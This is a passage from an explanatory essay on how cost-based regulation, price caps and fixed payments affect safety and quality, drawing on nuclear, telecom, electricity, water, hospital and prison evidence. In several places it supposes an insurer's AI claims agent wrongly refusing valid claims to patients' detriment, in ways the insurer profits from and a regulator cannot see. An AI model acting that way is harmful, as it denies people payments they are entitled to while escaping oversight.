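Weak cost incentives remove a reason to neglect safety, which helps only if the firm has some other reason to provide it. In the claims example, if the firm gets none of the benefit, k is 0 and it spends nothing on safety at any positive value of b. If the regulator then repaid costs, it would give up savings on software and office rent and get no extra checks, so it might as well set a pure price cap.

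Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit and needs a reward only to go beyond it. Leaving such motives out of earlier models with one task did not affect their conclusions, but with two tasks the case for a fixed wage depends on them. The assumption seems reasonable for doctors, who have professional standards and may meet their patients again. It is less obviously true of a company, where the people who set the budget may never see a refused claim. An insurer that replaces its examiners with an AI agent also loses whatever care they took without being asked, unless the agent's training and instructions make up for it.

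Even a firm with some concern for safety can take advantage of having its costs repaid. At b = 0.5, it pays 50 cents for each dollar's worth of doctors' time or new furniture, and the regulator sees the same rise in C either way. A firm can therefore collect repayments under a generous scheme without becoming any safer. This problem does not appear in the claims example because the firm there has nothing else to spend the money on.

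Repayment also covers only the costs that appear in the accounts. If the insurer keeps its agent away from urgent cases, it may lose business to a faster competitor. That lost business is a cost of safety, but it isn't recorded as one, so lowering b does not reduce the insurer's loss.

A regulator that cannot verify safety but can see accidents could use fines to give firms a reason to prevent them. Laffont (1995), in *Regulation, Moral Hazard and Insurance of Environmental Risks*, modelled a monopoly that can put effort into cutting costs, preventing accidents or both, and showed how strong cost incentives may conflict with safety. He assumed that the two kinds of effort were perfect substitutes. Hiriart and Thomas (2015), in *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly*, dropped this assumption and found that a regulator could always induce both, though sometimes only by leaving the firm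 with large profits.

To see where these profits come from, suppose that prevention takes $1 million worth of effort from a firm's managers, which the regulator cannot see, and lowers the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%. Prevention then lowers the chance of a fine by two percentage points, so the fine must be at least $50 million to make the effort worthwhile. If the firm has no assets and cannot be left with a loss, the regulator must first pay it the $50 million that a fine would take back. After an average of $500,000 in fines and $1 million in effort, the firm keeps about $48.5 million. Hiriart and Thomas call this surplus the limited liability rent.

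The strength of the cost incentive affects this sum. If managers who are already working hard to save money find prevention more tiring, its cost might rise to $1.5 million, and the fine would have to rise to $75 million. The regulator may then prefer weaker cost incentives so that it can leave the firm a smaller rent. Hiriart and Thomas also identify the opposite case, in which harder work on costs reduces the rent and the regulator should demand more of that work than it otherwise would. If the rents are too expensive in any form, the regulator gives up on cost-cutting altogether to protect prevention. Laffont had already reached this result for accidents that are almost as likely with care as without it.

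Every version of this argument requires the regulator to see the accident and connect it to the firm. If only one in ten accidents were detected, the $50 million fine would have to be $500 million. When a wrongful refusal looks like a correct one, the regulator has no accident to fine the firm for, so Hiriart and Thomas's more hopeful conclusion does not apply.

### When care also saves money

Strong cost incentives reduce safety only if greater safety raises the insurer's costs, and some safety checks lower them. Suppose a check costs the insurer $1 a claim and prevents errors that would have cost it $1.20 to correct. Its recorded cost falls by 20 cents a claim, and it keeps a share b of that saving, or 20b cents. It keeps all 20 cents under a fixed price (b = 1) and nothing when the regulator repays all its costs (b = 0). For this kind of check, a stronger cost incentive makes the insurer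 more careful.

Whether cost pressure reduces an error depends on who bears the loss. If an insurer's AI agent approves a claim twice, the insurer loses money, so a cost-conscious insurer will look hard for such errors. If the agent refuses a valid claim and the patient gives up, the insurer saves the price of the treatment. The same cost pressure could therefore make the agent better at detecting overpayments and worse at detecting wrongful refusals. A regulator who looked only at the total number of errors might see an improvement.

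In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, K₁₂ is negative when tasks are complements, so more effort on speed makes care easier. An examiner who sorts her files well can settle them faster and is also more likely to notice a missing scan. If each unit of speed added half a unit of care instead of displacing it, the insurer should pay her $14 for a unit of speed worth $10. The extra $4 is an indirect payment for care that the insurer cannot measure. This works only while greater speed brings greater care. If she finds a faster method that skips the sorting, the insurer will still pay the extra $4 per unit of speed, even though she is taking less care.

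Ovaere considers a related case in which effort to save money also makes quality cheaper to provide. A stronger cost incentive then gives the company more reason to economise on quality but also makes it better at producing it, so quality could rise or fall. In the particular cost functions Ovaere worked through, quality fell. In one of them, the shortfall from perfect quality is proportional to b to the power 0.4, so raising b from 0.5 to 1 increases the shortfall by about 32% if the payment for quality stays the same. Because Ovaere's companies are paid for quality, they have a stronger reason to protect it than a firm whose safety nobody can verify.

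In other models, price caps raise some kinds of quality and lower others. *The effects of regulatory reform on quality* (Kidokoro, 2002) distinguishes quality that depends on investment from quality that depends on effort. According to Ovaere's summary, a price cap reduced the first kind and increased the second. On a railway, adding track would take investment, while dispatching trains on time would mostly take effort. A company that keeps its profits has more reason to make that effort than one whose profits the regulator fixes.

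The harm from reduced investment can outweigh the gains in efficiency. Kidokoro's *Regulatory Reform and the Congestion of Urban Railways* simulates Japan's commuter lines and measures quality by congestion, the ratio of passengers to nominal capacity. In the simulation, moving from rate-of-return regulation to a price cap made the railways run efficiently but substantially reduced their capacity and left society worse off overall. The excess investment that Averch and Johnson criticised was useful here because passengers valued the extra space. Kidokoro also considers modified price caps that would be consistent with relieving congestion.

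In a doctoral thesis on water companies, Thanacoody found a similar division in data from Eastern Europe, where companies under price caps lost more water from their pipes but gave customers better service. Price caps may not have caused these differences between companies, but the differences are still a reason not to judge a scheme by one measure of quality, particularly one that customers can see. A deployer under pressure to save money might answer complaints promptly and keep its system running all day, but spend less on the second doctor, whose work customers don't notice.

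The conflict between cost and quality also weakens if the regulator has even a rough signal of quality. *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002) examines a regulator who receives such a signal and can compare firms with related levels of productivity. Under the best contract, managers' effort and spending on quality rise and fall together. Such a signal may not help much with rare accidents, because a year without an accident is weak evidence about a firm's true risk.

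Within one industry, some safety work may save money while other safety work costs money. At a nuclear power station, maintenance that prevents a sudden shutdown protects income, but an inspection that requires operators to switch off the reactor loses the plant a day's sales.

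## What happened when nuclear plants were paid by performance?

A nuclear reactor costs a lot to build but little to run. When one stops, the electricity company that owns it has to burn more coal, oil or gas, or buy power. Under cost-based regulation, American companies could usually recover this extra cost from their customers, unless the state's utility commission decided that they had run the reactor badly. *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Generation Facilities by State PUCs* (Saltzman, 1984) describes a Maryland case in which a nut from hoisting equipment fell into a turbine and damaged it, stopping the reactor for 17 days. The commission made the company bear a quarter of the replacement cost.

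Companies could not easily predict how such hearings would end. From the late 1970s, a number of states instead set targets for their reactors and adjusted companies' income based on the results. Most used the capacity factor, which is the electricity a reactor generates as a share of what it would generate at full power all year.

*Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants by State Regulators* (Martin, Baker and Olson, 1991) counted 21 programmes covering 60 reactors in 16 states. Only 11 tied money to nuclear performance by a formula fixed in advance. In seven others, state regulators used targets as a guide when deciding which costs to repay, and the remaining three looked at broader results such as a company's total fuel bill. The states mainly wanted cheaper electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, was responsible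 for safety and paid for the survey because it was worried about the formulas' possible effects.

### The Arkansas formula

Arkansas introduced one of the harshest programmes in 1980, for the two reactors that Arkansas Power and Light owned. According to Saltzman, the early rules set target capacity factors of about 73% and 72% between refuellings. The company paid the full cost of replacement power if a reactor fell short of its target, and kept the fuel savings if the reactor exceeded it. After a stoppage had lasted 30 days, the company's share of the replacement cost dropped to 10%. Customers paid for replacement power during refuelling, up to a limit of ten weeks for one reactor and eight for the other.

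In the earlier cost model, the company's share *b* of the cost of an idle reactor was 1 for the first month and 0.1 after that. Suppose the missing power cost $500,000 a day to replace. A 30-day stoppage would cost the company $15 million, and each further day only $50,000. On day 40, a manager who doubted a repaired pump could test it for ten more days for $500,000. If he restarted at once and the pump failed, the company would bear the full cost for the first month of a new stoppage. The rule therefore encouraged haste in the first month and long stoppages afterwards, when customers paid 90% of the cost of any extra caution. Saltzman lists this second incentive among the programme's faults. Another was that the company could schedule refuelling for the summer peak, so that any overrun would fall in the autumn and cost it less.

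The formula could also penalise a company that met its targets on average. It valued each month's output at that month's average fossil fuel cost, which was lower when the reactors were running. Suppose a reactor beat its target by 100,000 megawatt-hours in a month when that cost was $30 per megawatt-hour, and missed by the same amount in a month when it was $40. The company would gain $3 million and lose $4 million, a net loss of $1 million, although its output over the two months was on target.

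More seriously, the formula made no allowance for shutdowns that the NRC had ordered. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC required many changes to existing plants. Before 1976, such orders had reduced reactors' capacity factors by less than 1%. For pressurised-water reactors, the more common type in America, the reduction was over 16% by 1979 and still about 7% in 1982. The company could therefore lose money for shutting a reactor to install safety equipment that the law required.

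The table gives the yearly totals that Martin, Baker and Olson report.

| Year | Reward or penalty ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1980 | −17.7 |
| 1981 | −9.9 |
| 1982 | −30.5 |
| 1983 | −37.3 |
| 1984 | −10.9 |
| 1985 | −10.0 |
| 1986 | −9.1 |
| 1987 | −4.8 |
| 1988 | +0.4 |
| 1989 | +0.5 |

The 1982 penalty was more than a quarter of the company's net income of about $107 million that year. Penalties of this size could get a manager's attention. But the improvement over the decade is hard to interpret, because the commission softened the rules in 1983. From then on, the company paid the full replacement cost for only 30 days of stoppages in any twelve months, however many times a reactor stopped. By 1990 the company was earning rewards so easily that the survey predicted another revision.

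The size of the penalty depended on the details of the rules. The S. M. Stoller Corporation, a consultancy working for California's regulator, calculated the company's net penalty for the first three years at about $44 million, somewhat less than the $58 million in the table. Under revisions that Arkansas was considering, it calculated a penalty of about $4 million for the same reactors with the same stoppages.

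Other states used milder incentives. California applied no reward or penalty to the San Onofre 2 reactor while its capacity factor stayed between 55% and 80%, and split the costs or savings outside that range equally between the company and its customers. But in 1988 it approved a much stronger incentive for Diablo Canyon, a settlement planned to last 28 years that paid the owner a set price for each unit of electricity. The owner therefore bore the risk of breakdowns, long stoppages and new safety requirements.

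### Hasty restarts or better maintenance

Paying nuclear plants by performance could make them either less safe or safer. A company that loses money whenever its reactor stands idle may put off repairs, rush those it cannot avoid and restart before the plant is ready. But breakdowns also leave a reactor idle, often for longer than planned work does, so the company also has a reason to repair parts before they fail. Each sudden shutdown this prevents is one fewer occasion on which the operators and emergency systems have to work perfectly.

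Both effects could occur at the same plant. In the spring, the owner might replace a pump that keeps failing, and in December, when the plant is close to its target for the year, the owner might keep it running for three weeks with a worn valve.

Most companies told Martin, Baker and Olson that the programmes had made no appreciable difference to how they ran their reactors. In one case, managers had given preventive maintenance and safe operation a higher priority, and their budgets had risen. But the companies were answering telephone interviews for a survey for their safety regulator, and were unlikely to admit cutting corners. The NRC believed that the effect on safety was small but had not studied it in detail. Its staff examined the finances of nine programmes and concluded that one would gradually lower the priority of safety at its reactors as the company's money problems grew.

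Kavanaugh, Monroe and Wood (1996), in *An Analysis of the Impacts of Economic Incentive Programs*, studied what companies spent on operation and maintenance, excluding fuel, from 1986 to 1990. They used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to separate the effect of the programmes from that of a plant's age and size, its owner's finances, federal and state regulation, and the price of replacement power.

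Plants in states with a programme spent about $2.3 million a year more than plants elsewhere. Programmes that attached rewards or penalties to bands of capacity factor added about $1.5 million. Averaged over all the plants in the sample, including those with no programme, the extra spending came to $1.32 million a year, or slightly more than 1%. Financially weaker companies reacted more strongly.

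This is some evidence against the fear that the formulas would lead plants to neglect maintenance. But it only concerns spending, and Kavanaugh, Monroe and Wood left the link to safety for later work. Overtime for a crew rushing to restart a reactor raises maintenance spending, as does a careful overhaul. States may also have been more likely to adopt a programme when their reactors had problems, and such reactors need more spending anyway. The regression can correct for this only to the extent that its other variables reflect those problems.

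A more direct test by Verma, Mitnick and Marcus (1999) found mixed effects on safety, according to Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013).

### Why the NRC did not want its ratings used for pay

If output was a poor guide to safety, a state could instead tie payments to the NRC's safety ratings. NRC inspectors periodically graded each plant under the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). In 1987, New York's commission proposed to base rewards and penalties on these grades and on the NRC's enforcement record, but later withdrew the plan. Massachusetts went ahead in 1989 with a settlement for the Pilgrim reactor that combined its capacity factor, five other performance indicators and its SALP grades.

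The NRC objected to this use of its grades, which it had designed mainly to decide where to send inspectors. The grades covered selected areas of a plant's work, which could change between reports, and they were based on judgement, not an absolute scale. The useful part of a report was its account of what was wrong and why. The NRC expected that if a grade was worth millions of dollars, managers would look for quick ways to raise it, even where a slower repair would do more for safety.

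It also feared losing information. Martin, Baker and Olson explain that inspectors depended on plant staff to tell them about problems that routine inspections would miss. An operator who reports a sticking valve helps the inspector, but under the Massachusetts plan the report might also have lowered the plant's grade and cost her employer money. If operators reported less as a result, the grades would have become less accurate just as they became more important. A large penalty might also have taken money that a barely satisfactory plant needed for improvements.

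The plan's defenders had thought about some of these dangers. The Massachusetts Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group that helped negotiate the settlement, told the NRC that it had hired experts to find indicators that matched Pilgrim's recurring faults, encouraged prompt maintenance and gave early warning of trouble. Using several indicators makes it harder to improve the total by working on only one, but an operator still has less reason to speak freely to the inspector if what she says can affect the grade.

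### Thresholds and short periods

In October 1990 the NRC published a draft policy on all such programmes. Chilk (1990), in *Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities*, notes that the agency's chairman thought the policy unnecessary at the time. Of the 37 comments on the draft, 14 came from state utility commissions, most of which maintained that sensible programmes did not harm safety. *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991), the final text that NRC staff submitted in May, kept the objection to paying by SALP grades and warned states against using sharp thresholds and short measurement periods in their formulas. The NRC published the final policy in July 1991.

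With a sharp threshold, a small change in performance moves a large sum of money. Under Colorado's rule for the Fort St. Vrain reactor, the owner had to refund its whole return on the plant, about $9.7 million a year, if the capacity factor in a test year was below 50%. Suppose the reactor is on course for 50.3% near the end of a test year, and an engineer finds a leaking valve. A two-day stop to repair it would lower the capacity factor by about half a point, and the company would owe the $9.7 million. If the same sum were spread evenly over ten points, the stop would cost the company about $500,000. The NRC suggested a reasonably broad band around the target in which the company neither gains nor loses. As Stoller had pointed out in 1983, a band helps only if the payments start small at its edges, since otherwise it moves the threshold.

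Short measurement periods can discourage maintenance, which reduces output now but prevents losses later. Suppose stopping a reactor for 14 days this year prevents a 30-day breakdown next year. This year's capacity factor falls by nearly four points, but the three-year average rises by about one and a half. If the formula pays the same for every point, a patient company would recover this year's loss next year and might not mind being measured annually. But a manager whose bonus depends on this year's figure would mind, and so would a company close to a threshold. The NRC gave a rolling average over three or four years as an example of a longer-term measure. It thought safety and profit tended to conflict under short-term measures and align under long-term ones.

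The final text also added options for states to consider. They could base targets on the industry average, so that a problem common to all reactors would not count against one owner. They could let companies use a good year to offset a bad one, or measure a company's whole system instead of a single reactor. Each option reduces the money at stake in any one decision to stop or restart a reactor, and so weakens the reward for running a particular reactor well.

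### Reactors sold to unregulated owners

Incentives changed much more about ten years later. From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and regulated companies transferred about half of the country's reactors to owners who sold power at market prices. The new owners could not pass the cost of a stoppage on to customers who had no other supplier. Hausman quotes government figures that put fuel and other variable costs at about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and about 4.1 cents for fossil-fuel steam plants. If the fossil plants' costs set the market price, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose about $450,000 for each day the reactor was shut down.

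Hausman compared safety before and after the transfers at 103 reactors, using a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at plants that stayed regulated from the change at plants that were sold. If sudden shutdowns fell from 10 to 7 at the sold plants and from 10 to 8 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be one fewer shutdown, because the other two would probably have disappeared anyway. The method assumes that safety would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the sales. From 1996 to 1998, before any of the sales, the groups had similar safety records, though the reactors that were later sold had generated less electricity, partly because a few of them had long stoppages.

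The table shows her estimates for three kinds of event. Initiating events are unplanned shutdowns and other unplanned changes in power. The NRC takes escalated enforcement action, such as a fine, when it finds a serious violation. The reactors ran more after they were sold, which gave more opportunities for something to go wrong, so the last column shows the change for a given level of output.

| Event | Change after sale | Change for the same output |
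|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Escalated enforcement | −35% | −42% |

Workers' total exposure to radiation also fell by 25%. But the safety events studied are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The average reactor had slightly less than one initiating event a year, so a 17% reduction means one fewer every six or seven years. Hausman's figures for initiating events are also compatible with an increase of up to 6%. After adjustment for output, the falls in initiating events and enforcement actions were statistically significant at the 5% level, but the fall in fires was not. The published version, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014), concludes that safety improved.

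Lei and Tsai (2019) disputed the result for initiating events in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, they found much smaller and less significant effects. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008, the effect was no longer significant in any version of the test. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same journal.

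The effect depends on two years out of about twenty, so it only weakly supports the claim that market incentives made reactors safer. The more modest claim, that they did not make reactors noticeably more dangerous, is better supported, because neither side reports a significant deterioration and the findings on fires and enforcement actions do not depend on how one counts shutdowns. Even that result would surprise anyone who expected owners with a stronger reason to cut costs to run their reactors less safely.

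### What a count of shutdowns leaves out

Unplanned shutdowns have advantages as a countable proxy for safety, which nobody can observe. An owner can hardly hide one, because meters record the power a plant sends to the grid. A sudden shutdown also means that something has gone wrong, and many of the sequences that could end in a damaged core start with one.

There is almost no evidence about the risk that matters most, a meltdown. About 50 reactors changed hands. If all of them ran for ten years without a meltdown, or 500 reactor-years, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the risk at 3 in 500 per reactor per year. A group of 50 reactors with that risk would have a meltdown about every three years. No one believes the risk was that high, but the clean record alone could not rule it out, or show whether the sales had doubled or halved the risk. Hausman (2014) acknowledges in a summary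 of her work that catastrophic risk cannot be measured directly, and that she has to presume it rises and falls with the events she can count.

That presumption is reasonable for pumps and turbines. It is weaker for spent fuel storage and security guards, which a plant can neglect for years without losing output. Even for the reactor itself, a fall in shutdowns is ambiguous, because an owner can achieve it by maintaining equipment better or by running through warning signs that would have made a more cautious operator stop.

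Hausman's other measures make the second explanation less likely. Fires and enforcement actions would probably have risen if the new owners had been ignoring warnings. She also found that the NRC less often caught the sold plants withholding information or punishing workers who raised safety concerns, though such cases are too rare to prove much.

She thinks the improvement occurred because a serious fault stops a reactor from earning money. A damaged turbine stops by itself, but a plant with a neglected emergency pump may keep generating until the NRC orders it to close. She doubts that the result would hold under weaker safety regulation. Owners are also liable for only part of the damage from a major accident, so their own incentive to prevent one is too weak.

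The insurer does not lose income in this way when its AI agent makes a mistake. The agent can wrongly refuse a claim and go on deciding others, and the refusal saves the insurer money. To put the insurer in the position of a reactor owner, a regulator would need the power to switch the agent off and some way of knowing when to do so.

Even for reactors, the link depends on future sales. Hausman warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon has little future income to protect and might skip repairs that would pay for themselves if the plant ran for another ten years.

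## What happened to quality under price caps and fixed payments elsewhere?

Telephone companies, electricity networks, water companies and hospitals can let quality fall without losing much income. A reactor with a serious fault stops earning money, but a telephone company that takes three days to repair a line instead of one still collects most of the month's rental. From the 1980s onwards, governments moved many of these organisations from cost-based payment to price caps or fixed payments, and economists tried to measure how quality changed.

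### Telephone faults and repairs

BT's first price cap, in 1984, set no standard for faults or repairs. BT stopped publishing its quality figures around the time of its sale and resumed only in 1987, under pressure from the new telephone regulator, Oftel. Telecommunications Cost Management's *Three Factors Limiting the Power of Incentives*, a post on an industry blog, reports that quality declined shortly after the sale, but the missing figures make it hard to know how far it fell.

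BT's service was certainly poor by the late 1980s. Noam, in *The Quality of Regulation in Regulating Quality*, compared it with New York Telephone's.

| Measure | New York Telephone | BT |
|---|---|---|
| Long-distance calls blocked | under 1% | 3.6% |
| Service orders filled | 92% within 5 business days | 62% within 8 business days |
| Complaints to the company per line | 0.04 | 0.22 |

BT had old equipment and traditional management long before it had a price cap, so these gaps do not measure the cap's effect. New York's telephones also failed badly around 1970, under cost-based regulation. Noam blames those failures on low forecasts of demand, poor maintenance and a shortage of skilled staff.

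New York's regulator responded in 1972 with an index of five measures for each large exchange, including fault reports and the wait for a dial tone. If an exchange scored badly for three months in a row, the company paid that exchange's customers rebates of up to 20% out of its profits. Companies paid about $200,000 in the first year and nothing more by the time Noam wrote, although the regulator had tightened the standards twice. This may be because the threat of rebates worked or because the threshold was easy to clear. Statewide averages also did not show a decline in service in Brooklyn, Queens and the Bronx that lasted until 1987.

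The best American evidence on price caps comes from *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004), which covers 1991 to 2002. Under price caps and earnings sharing, telephone companies installed new lines faster, received fewer fault reports and had more satisfied customers. But they missed more of their promised installation dates and took longer to fix reported faults. *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality* (Sappington, 2003) found similarly mixed results in the earlier literature.

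One possible explanation is that a digital exchange breaks down less often and also costs less to run, so a company under a price cap has two reasons to buy one. A larger repair crew only adds to its costs. Noam's figures fit this explanation, although most of them predate price caps. Transmission quality and dial tones improved after the breakup of AT&T's national monopoly in 1984, while the share of home visits that New York Telephone missed rose from 10% to 15%. Kidokoro's railways had no such reason to invest, because extra track did not save them money.

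Regulators could measure all of these aspects of service quality, so they could add standards for them to a price cap, as New York did in 1995. *Price Regulation and Incentives* (Sappington, 2000) explains that New York Telephone could extend its plan by two years only if its service quality stayed above set thresholds and its prices were at least 4.5% below those of other large companies.

### Power cuts with and without standards

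Electricity regulators usually measure reliability by the average number of power cuts and the average minutes without power per customer each year. If a fault cuts off 10,000 of a company's 100,000 customers for two hours, it adds 0.1 to the first figure and 12 minutes to the second.

Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka used these figures in a 2010 study of 78 American electricity companies between 1993 and 1999. Some companies had price caps or similar schemes, some of which came with explicit quality standards. Strong cost incentives were associated with significantly longer power cuts, though not clearly with more frequent ones, except where quality standards were in place, which avoided the increase in duration.

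The difference between duration and frequency makes sense. A company that dismisses repair crews will immediately take longer to restore power, but if it stops replacing old cables, the extra faults may take ten years to appear. A seven-year study could miss much of that damage. States also chose their own rules, and those that adopted standards may have supervised their companies more closely in other ways.

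Later American data give weaker support for standards. In a student paper, *The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, Malla examined 62 companies from 1998 to 2011. Customers lost power for an average of 108 minutes a year at companies with standards and 144 minutes at the others. But after allowing for differences such as customer density and underground cables, Malla attributed only a reduction of just under 4% in outage time to the standards, and found no significant effect on how often outages occurred. Companies with standards spent more per customer on operations and maintenance, which probably explains some of the improvement.

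*Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) studied 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean and found that power cuts fell after regulators introduced financial incentives for quality.

Malla's figures exclude any interruption shorter than five minutes. They also exclude major storms, so a company could dismiss the reserve crews it needs only after a hurricane and keep the same score.

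Joskow describes rules that Britain's energy regulator set in 2004. They put about 4% of an electricity distribution company's revenue at risk for poor service and set no overall limit on its rewards for good service. In normal weather, a household without power for more than 24 hours could claim £50. A separate payment covered storms. For a home that uses 20 kilowatt-hours a day, £50 for a 24-hour outage is £2.50 per kilowatt-hour lost, many times the price of electricity.

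The regulator set its main rewards by dividing the revenue it wanted to put at risk by a range of performance around each company's target, rather than by using what reliability was worth to customers. One fewer interruption per 100 customers was therefore worth £290,000 to London's network in 2005/06 and £70,000 to South Wales's. London's network has more customers, but Joskow still considers the method rather arbitrary, and says nobody really knows whether 4% is the right share of revenue to put at risk.

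British customers have had fewer and shorter power cuts since 1990, contrary to fears that price caps would ruin reliability. But the companies were also newly private and had new managers, and Joskow warns that the effects of these changes are difficult to separate from those of the caps.

### Water companies that took their own samples

A regulator can also count sewage leaks and failed water tests, but in England the regulator relied on the water companies to do much of the counting. Ofwat, the economic regulator for water, has capped companies' prices since privatisation in 1989 and reviews the caps every five years. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Promoting efficiency* uses Ofwat as an example of combining price incentives with checks on performance. A company whose treatment works performed badly could lose revenue at the next review.

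Southern Water, which serves the south-east coast, took its own samples of the treated sewage leaving its works. Between 2010 and 2017, its staff stopped the outflow from some works when a sample was due, for example by removing the sewage in tankers, so no failure could be recorded. Ofwat had already fined the company about £20 million in 2008 for misreporting its customer service.

In 2019, Ofwat fined the company £3 million and required it to return about £123 million to customers over five years. Part of this repayment was price-review penalties that the company had avoided through its false reports. Repaying avoided penalties only removes the gain from cheating, so it does not deter a company that might escape detection. In 2021, a criminal court fined the company a record £90 million for nearly 7,000 illegal sewage discharges between 2010 and 2015.

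The government has since tried to make companies' reports more reliable. The Water (Special Measures) Act, which became law in February 2025, allows courts to imprison executives for up to two years for obstructing an investigation. It also lets Ofwat ban bonuses at companies that fail certain standards, and requires companies to publicly report discharges from emergency sewage outlets within an hour. In July 2025, a review led by Jon Cunliffe recommended replacing Ofwat with a single water regulator. The government agreed and said it would also end companies' self-monitoring.

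A bonus ban gives executives another reason to hide failures, so it needs better monitoring to work. An automatic monitor on a sewage outlet is harder to cheat than a sample taken on a known date, but most of these monitors record only the times when sewage flows, not its volume or contents.

The condition of underground pipes is even harder to observe. A company can put off replacing a sewer for several price control periods before the sewer collapses. A government white paper in January 2026 therefore proposed regular inspections of pipes and treatment works, and a chief engineer for the new regulator. Creating that regulator required another Act of Parliament.

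### A fixed price for each hospital patient

Until 1983, Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people over 65, largely repaid hospitals for the costs of treating its patients. It then introduced prospective payment, which gives a hospital a fixed sum for each stay according to the patient's diagnosis. Medicare still pays this way, including for most of the AI that hospitals use on inpatients. The payment is

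weight for the diagnosis × local rate × (1 + teaching allowance) × (1 + allowance for treating poor patients)

Suppose a diagnosis has a weight of 2, the local rate is $5,000, and the two allowances are 10% and 5%. The hospital receives $11,550. If the patient stays another day at a cost of $800, the hospital receives nothing more, so its share *b* of that cost has risen from about 0 to 1. Hospitals had supported the change. According to *Effects of the Medicare Prospective Payment System on Hospital Cost Containment*, Congress had capped their payments in 1982 and let them keep only a small part of any savings.

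Hospitals responded quickly to fixed payments. *Follow the Money* (Cutler, 2006) reports that the average stay fell from seven or eight days in the 1960s and 1970s to fewer than six, even though patients were sicker.

Regulators could count days in hospital and deaths, but they could not tell whether a doctor had stopped ordering a useful test or a nurse had less time for each patient. In *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes under Prospective Payment*, Cutler (1995) therefore looked at deaths and readmissions, using records from 1981 to 1988. Healthcare Economist's *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes under Prospective Payment* (2006) explains that he compared hospitals under the federal system with those in Massachusetts, which adopted fixed payments two years later. He separated the effect of losing payment for extra treatment from the effect of receiving a higher or lower average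 price.

At hospitals whose average price fell, a larger share of deaths occurred in hospital or soon after discharge. The difference disappeared within a year of discharge. This suggests that lower prices brought some deaths forward by weeks or months, mostly among patients already close to death. A study that counted deaths only at one year would have missed this effect.

Readmissions also rose after hospitals lost payment for extra treatment, but Cutler attributes the increase to changes in accounting, not to sicker patients. A hospital receives one payment for treating two problems in a single stay, but it can receive two if it sends the patient home in between.

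Hospitals can also assign patients to better-paid diagnoses, which distorts the death rates. Suppose a hospital has 100 ordinary pneumonia patients, of whom 5% die, and 100 severe cases, of whom 20% die. If it reclassifies 50 ordinary patients as severe, the death rate among severe cases falls to 15%. The hospital earns more and appears safer, although it treats everyone as before.

Draper, Rogers and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care*, reduced this problem by collecting clinical details on how sick patients were at admission. They studied 16,758 patients at 300 hospitals who had one of five serious conditions, such as pneumonia or stroke. Half were treated before the reform and half after. Death rates fell for all five conditions, but the share of patients discharged in an unstable condition rose by three percentage points,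 a relative increase of 22%.

Sixteen percent of patients discharged in an unstable condition died within 90 days, compared with 10% of stable patients. If instability caused the whole difference, the extra unstable discharges would account for about 18 deaths per 10,000 patients. The true number is probably lower, because unstable patients are likely to be sicker in other ways. Care had been improving before 1983, and further improvement could easily have hidden an effect of this size. The whole country changed its payment system at once, so the researchers could not observe how many patients would have survived under the old rules.

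*New Evidence on Medicare's Prospective Payment System* (Qian, Russell and colleagues, 2005) found a higher risk of death in hospital and more discharges to nursing homes over a decade. The result on deaths is ambiguous because the statistical model compares risks over time spent in hospital. If recovering patients leave sooner, those who remain are sicker on average.

Evidence from other countries is no clearer. Switzerland introduced fixed payments per case in 2012, and *Association of the Swiss Diagnosis-Related Group Reimbursement System With Length of Stay* (Kutz, Gut and colleagues, 2019) followed 2.4 million patients from 2009 to 2015. Deaths in hospital fell and readmissions rose, but earlier discharge can lower hospital deaths because some patients die elsewhere instead. Hong Kong provides a better test because its public hospitals introduced fixed payments and later dropped them.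 *Evaluation of Length of Stay, Care Volume, In-Hospital Mortality* found that hospital deaths and emergency readmissions fell after the introduction but did not change significantly after the scheme ended, so the earlier improvement may have come from other reforms.

For hospitals, as for telephone companies, the level of the price affects quality as well as the power of the scheme does. Congress cut Medicare's hospital payments in 1997 without going back to repaying hospitals' costs. From 2001 to 2005, one-year death rates improved by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points less, depending on the condition, at hospitals with large cuts than at those with small cuts.

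From 2012, Medicare financially penalised hospitals that readmitted too many patients within 30 days, and recorded readmissions fell substantially. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* found no increase in deaths after discharge linked to the programme. Deaths among heart failure and pneumonia patients were rising, but the increase had begun more than three years before Medicare announced the programme. In 2018, however, Rishi Wadhera and colleagues did link the programme to an increase in deaths after discharge for those two conditions. Hospitals could also avoid some recorded readmissions by keeping returning patients under observation without formally admitting them.

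### Savings that a prison contract cannot forbid

Most American hospitals are non-profit, and their doctors have professional reasons to resist harmful savings. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny considered a contractor without such motives in a 1997 article on private prisons. A government can specify the size of cells and the number of guards in a contract, but not how much judgement a guard should show before using force. A contractor with a fixed fee can hire cheaper, less experienced guards and keep the saving. A public prison manager needs government approval for such a change and receives only part of the benefit.

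A simplified version of their model shows when this matters. Suppose finding savings of *x* million dollars takes effort worth *x*²/2 million dollars, and each dollar saved causes *h* dollars of harm. The contractor ignores the harm and chooses *x* = 1. The public manager receives half the saving after subtracting the harm, and so chooses *x* = (1 − *h*)/2. The net gain to society is (1 − *h*)*x* − *x*²/2.

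| Harm per dollar saved | Contractor's savings | Net gain | Public manager's savings | Net gain |
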